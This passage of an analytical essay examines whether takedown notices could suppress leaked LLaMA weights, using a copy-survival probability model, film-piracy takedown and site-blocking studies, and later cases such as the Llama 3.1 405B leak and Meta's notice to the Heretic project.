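The four repositories belonged to an account called Neko-Institute-of-Science. On *LLaMA-7B-HF*, the page for the smallest model, the owner also posted a magnet link to all four sizes for anyone who wanted to save Hugging Face's bandwidth. ChristopherKing42 had made much the same joke about saving Meta's bandwidth. The torrent's name includes the date 4 April 2023, two weeks after GitHub disabled llama-dl. The page was still up in November 2024, and Featherless still offered the model commercially in June 2026, in a listing titled *Neko-Institute-of-Science/LLaMA-7B-HF*.

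Other uploaders tried to show good faith. The owner of *origin llama 7b*, a Hugging Face repository that was online in April 2025, asked people to use it only if Meta had approved their application and they had lost their copy or could not convert it. The owner of another 7B copy on Hugging Face offered to delete it if it broke a policy they did not know about.

Few people were downloading these files by then. Each of those two pages showed three downloads in the previous month. Another copy, which Xiaodong posted as *llama-7b-hf*, was online in August 2026 and showed 14 downloads.

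The surviving copies are weaker evidence against the effectiveness of takedown notices than they seem. Meta is not known to have complained about any of them, and it had little reason to after it released Llama 2. The copies show that Meta did not keep searching for new uploads, but we cannot tell from them whether Hugging Face would have refused a second request. We also cannot tell from the files whether an uploader started from the leak or from an approved copy.

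### The chance that every copy disappears

Suppose that n people have the weights, and that each of them, independently of the others, keeps a copy they can share with probability p. Each person then has a probability of 1 − p of not keeping one. Multiplying these together gives the chance that nobody has one:

chance that no copy remains = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 1,000 holders independently has a 1% chance of keeping a copy, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The model almost certainly survives, even though on average 990 of the 1,000 holders have lost or deleted their copies.

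Nobody knows the true values for LLaMA. A thousand holders is probably too low, since Presser assumed that thousands of people had used his script. The 1% is made up. The table shows how the result changes with each number.

| Holders | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00003 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | Practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

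When p is small, the chance of total removal depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of surviving copies. With ten expected copies, the chance is nearly the same for 1,000 holders as for 10,000. A takedown campaign that halved p from 1% to 0.5% among 1,000 holders would raise the chance of total removal only to 0.7%. To reach an even chance, the campaign would have to cut p to about 0.07% by persuading or forcing 93% of the people who would have kept a shareable copy to give it up.

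The assumption that copies survive independently is weak, because copies on the same website can all disappear on the same day, as the 403 repositories in the llama-dl network did. Counting them as 403 separate chances of survival would have greatly overestimated the chance that at least one would survive.

People also lose interest at the same time. *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability* (Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues, 2009) studied 46,000 torrents and 29 million users, and reported that 38% of torrents became unavailable within the first month. That would hardly ever happen if enough downloaders decided independently when to stop sharing. It happens because people tend to stop sharing once they have what they want, and because a newer release can make everyone's copy less interesting at once. Llama 2 probably had this effect on LLaMA.

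A simple way to include such shared causes is to add a probability q that something makes all the holders give up together:

chance that no copy remains = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

If q is 5%, the answer is slightly over 5%, whether there are 1,000 holders or a million. The tiny number from the simpler formula therefore reflects its assumption more than the facts about LLaMA.

When a copy disappears from a public site, someone who still has the files may respond by uploading them again, as users of miqu promised to do. A dead torrent is also poor evidence that a file is gone. Kaune and colleagues found that torrents often went dead and came back in cycles. In torrents where nobody was sharing a complete set, 23.5% of the participants could still finish their downloads.

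The formula also counts all existing copies, including ones no newcomer could find. Within days of the leak, removing every copy of LLaMA was no longer feasible. Making the copies hard to find was more realistic, and research on pirated films gives some idea of how much that achieves.

### Takedowns and site blocking against film piracy

*Clickonomics* (Lauinger, Szydlowski and colleagues, 2013) measured how long pirated files lasted on "one-click hosters", websites such as Megaupload and Rapidshare that let anyone upload a large file and share a link to it. The researchers collected links from two blogs that specialised in new films, television programmes, music and software. They checked about 1.4 million files on 50 hosts over a total of 12 months in 2011 and 2012. Almost nothing in a random sample of posts was legal, so copyright owners could have demanded the removal of practically all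 the files.

On most hosts, more than half of the links still worked after 30 days. Deletions clustered in the first three to five days, and the researchers thought takedown notices caused most of these, because uploaders had no obvious reason to delete files so soon. They could not confirm this because hosts rarely disclosed why a file was gone. Some later deletions were probably automatic, since several hosts removed free users' files after a fixed period.

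The number of copies mattered more than how long any one link lasted. In March 2012, the typical film or programme on one of the blogs had 43 alternative download links. If each link had an independent 50% chance of lasting a month, the chance of losing all 43 would be about 1 in 9 trillion. The links were not independent, though, and one host, Uploaded, deleted more than 2,800 of the study's links in two days, against a daily average of about 400.

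Uploaders also switched hosts when one became stricter. After Rapidshare stopped paying people whose files were popular, and Hotfile began closing repeat infringers' accounts, uploads to both fell sharply while uploads to competitors rose. The blog had links to almost 300 hosts. Lauinger and colleagues concluded that takedowns were visible and a nuisance to downloaders, but had a limited effect on whether people could get the content.

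Copyright owners get better results when they act against many sites at once. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared three occasions when British courts ordered internet providers to block access to piracy sites, though the orders did not remove any files from the internet.

| Date of block | Sites blocked | Use of other piracy sites | Use of paid streaming sites |
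|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | Rose for torrent sites | No lasting change |
| November 2013 | 19 | Fell for file hosts, with no fall for torrent sites | Rose |
| November 2014 | 53 | Fell | Rose |

For the 2014 block, the researchers used browsing records from 24,620 people between August 2014 and February 2015. The block applied to everyone in the country, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so they compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them. If both groups' habits would have changed in the same way without the block, any extra change among the frequent visitors was due to the block.

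Visits to the blocked sites fell by 88%. Use of paid streaming sites rose by between 7% and 12% among affected users overall, and by about 1% more for each additional monthly visit a person had made to the blocked sites beforehand. The fall in visits to other piracy sites is less certain because heavy users' visits were already declining slightly before the block, and the researchers did not claim to know exactly how large the fall was.

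Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference between 2012 and the later years mainly to the effort of finding and learning to use a new site. A Pirate Bay user probably already knew another torrent site. When 19 or 53 sites disappeared at once, many people knew no other site, and paying became easier than finding one.

A 2016 study by Reimers examined a takedown effort closer to Meta's. Publishers had paid a company to find pirated e-books, send takedown notices and have the links removed from search results. Sales of the protected titles rose by about 15%.

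Danaher, Smith and Telang disclosed in an earlier version of *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2015) that their research centre at Carnegie Mellon University received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which they said had no control over the work. Their finding that blocking The Pirate Bay failed gives some reason to trust their other findings, because the association would not have wanted that result.

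### How far the results apply to weights

In one respect, model weights should be easier to suppress than films. A film fits on almost any file host, but the full LLaMA set was 235 GB, and few services would let strangers download that much for free. Hobbyists also wanted repositories their software could load from directly. Hugging Face therefore became much more important for models than any single host was for films, and a persistent takedown campaign there could have removed a large share of the convenient copies.

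The way people use the files, however, suggests that takedowns hinder LLaMA users less than film pirates. Someone who pirates films wants a new one every few days and runs into blocked sites repeatedly. A LLaMA user has to download the weights only once and can then run the model for years without visiting any website, so later takedowns don't affect them.

The success reported in the film studies also depended on people having a legal alternative. In March 2023, someone who could not find LLaMA could apply to Meta and wait, pay OpenAI for access to a different model, or try one of the weaker open models. From July, they could download Llama 2 from Meta itself, which gave them a legal alternative to the leaked weights, roughly as Netflix had given British film pirates an alternative to pirated films.

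Success also means something different for model weights than for films. A studio gains if 10% of pirates start paying, even if the other 90% carry on. If the aim is to keep a model from criminals, as the senators wanted, a takedown that discourages nine out of ten casual users may not stop a single determined one. The film studies offer some support for notices as a way to protect sales and licences, but very little for notices as a safety measure.

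### Who changed their behaviour

Takedown notices probably influenced people with reputations and institutions to protect, and may help explain why the Alpaca, Vicuna and llama.cpp teams were cautious. A company selling a product would have had more to lose, because Meta could find it and it had the money to pay damages.

The effect of the notices is hard to separate from that of the licence, though. LMSYS cited the licence as its reason for withholding Vicuna's full weights, and Stanford announced Alpaca a week before Meta's contractor wrote to GitHub. The notices may have mattered mostly as a sign that Meta took its terms seriously. Even if no file disappeared, that sign could have deterred large companies, which could have brought LLaMA to far more people than a magnet link on a forum did.

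Notices can also delay the spread of copies, which is most useful at the start because models lose their lead quickly. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks Meta's largest model of July 2024 second of 67 models on the research group's combined scale at release, and 169th of 248 by June 2026. Llama 2 came out 138 days after the first LLaMA torrent. A delay of several weeks in that period would have been useful to Meta, but the torrent was working before Meta sent its first notice.

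A model remains just as capable when it falls in the rankings. Someone who found LLaMA good enough for writing fraudulent messages in 2023 could use the same file today. Delaying access to the weights helps a developer stay ahead of competitors, but it helps potential victims only if they use the time to prepare.

Meta's takedown notice probably added little to the publicity for llama-dl, because Presser's announcement had reached a large audience two weeks before Meta's contractor wrote to GitHub. Critics often argue that takedowns draw attention to what they are meant to hide, and Meta's published notice did include llama-dl's address, which later worked again.

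The more serious objection is that notices mainly affect people who obey them. The owners of the 402 forks lost access to their repositories, but anyone planning to misuse the model could still download it by torrent.

### Llama 3.1 405B and WizardLM 2

In July 2024, a copy of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model yet, seems to have leaked a day before its official release. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter published on release day, reported that the model had allegedly appeared on Hugging Face the day before and that people could download it through 4chan. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* dated the report to the early morning of 23 July. The two accounts are compatible, since early morning in China is still the previous day in the United States.

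Longport, an investment news service, reported that the download was about 763.84 GB. That size is consistent with the claim that it was the full model, but doesn't prove it, because anyone can make a file that large. At 16 bits per parameter, 405 billion parameters take up 810 billion bytes, or 754 GB in the binary units many programs display, which is within about 1% of the reported figure.

The repository on Hugging Face soon disappeared. NewBeeNLP thought its owner had failed to make it private in time, which would make the leak an accident by someone with early access. There is no public sign of a takedown notice, and one would have achieved little, because Meta released the weights itself on 23 July. At 11 MB/s, the faster of Presser's two torrent speeds in 2023, the download would have taken more than 20 hours. The official version was probably available before many of the people who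 started the download had finished.

The leak does show how a model's size can help its developer. Storing the 405B model took about 60 times as much space as storing LLaMA-7B, and few hobbyists could run it, so both n and p would be lower in the survival formula. If Meta had planned to keep the model private, a notice to Hugging Face on the first day might have been more effective than it was for LLaMA.

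Withdrawing a model quickly does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded it in the meantime and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft controlled the original page and could clear it without a notice, just as Meta could disable its own download link, but neither step removed the copies.

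### Meta's notice to the Heretic project

No developer seems to have publicly answered a leak of model weights with takedown notices in 2025 or 2026, although a private request would leave no trace. Anthropic's notices over Claude Code concerned source code. The closest recent test is the legal notice that a company acting for Meta sent in May 2026 to the Heretic project, which publishes a program for modifying language models, along with models made with it. That notice involved weights that Meta had released itself.

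The notice led the project to take down its modified Llama models. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* summarises the project's statement that it was "recanting" the models, a play on the name Heretic. The project also mentioned the lawsuits over how Meta had created Llama. AI-Radar reported that the project said 168 models from 23 competitors ranked above Llama on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The project may not have lost much by giving up the Llama models.

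Meta was in a better legal position than in 2023. Later versions of Llama came with a public licence, so Meta could argue that the project, unlike the people who used the LLaMA torrent, had accepted its terms. It is unclear whether the notice relied on the licence, on copyright or on both. The project also had a maintainer Meta could contact, the GitHub user p-e-w, who was the only person who could change its main repository.

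But the notice prompted the project to make itself harder to remove. In the same statement, it announced an official mirror on Codeberg, a code-hosting service in Germany, and promised more mirrors and technical measures to keep its models available without relying on any one company. A German host is still subject to copyright law, so the mirror protects mainly against removal by GitHub or a problem limited to the United States.

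The Heretic Project said in a GitHub discussion that its Codeberg mirror was read-only, so volunteers could copy the program from it but not collaborate there. It had also put its official releases on IPFS, a network that, like BitTorrent, identifies files by their contents and lets anyone store them. The project asked readers to save the identifiers and post them publicly. One participant warned that if GitHub removed the main repository, its forks would be removed too, as had happened with llama-dl.

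All of this protected the program, whose releases are only 200 to 300 kilobytes each, small enough for volunteers to store easily. The models are tens of thousands of times larger. p-e-w gave model access the lowest grade because "everything" was still on Hugging Face, apart from a few copies that users had uploaded to ModelScope, a Chinese site. At that point, a notice to Hugging Face could still have cut off the main source of the project's models.
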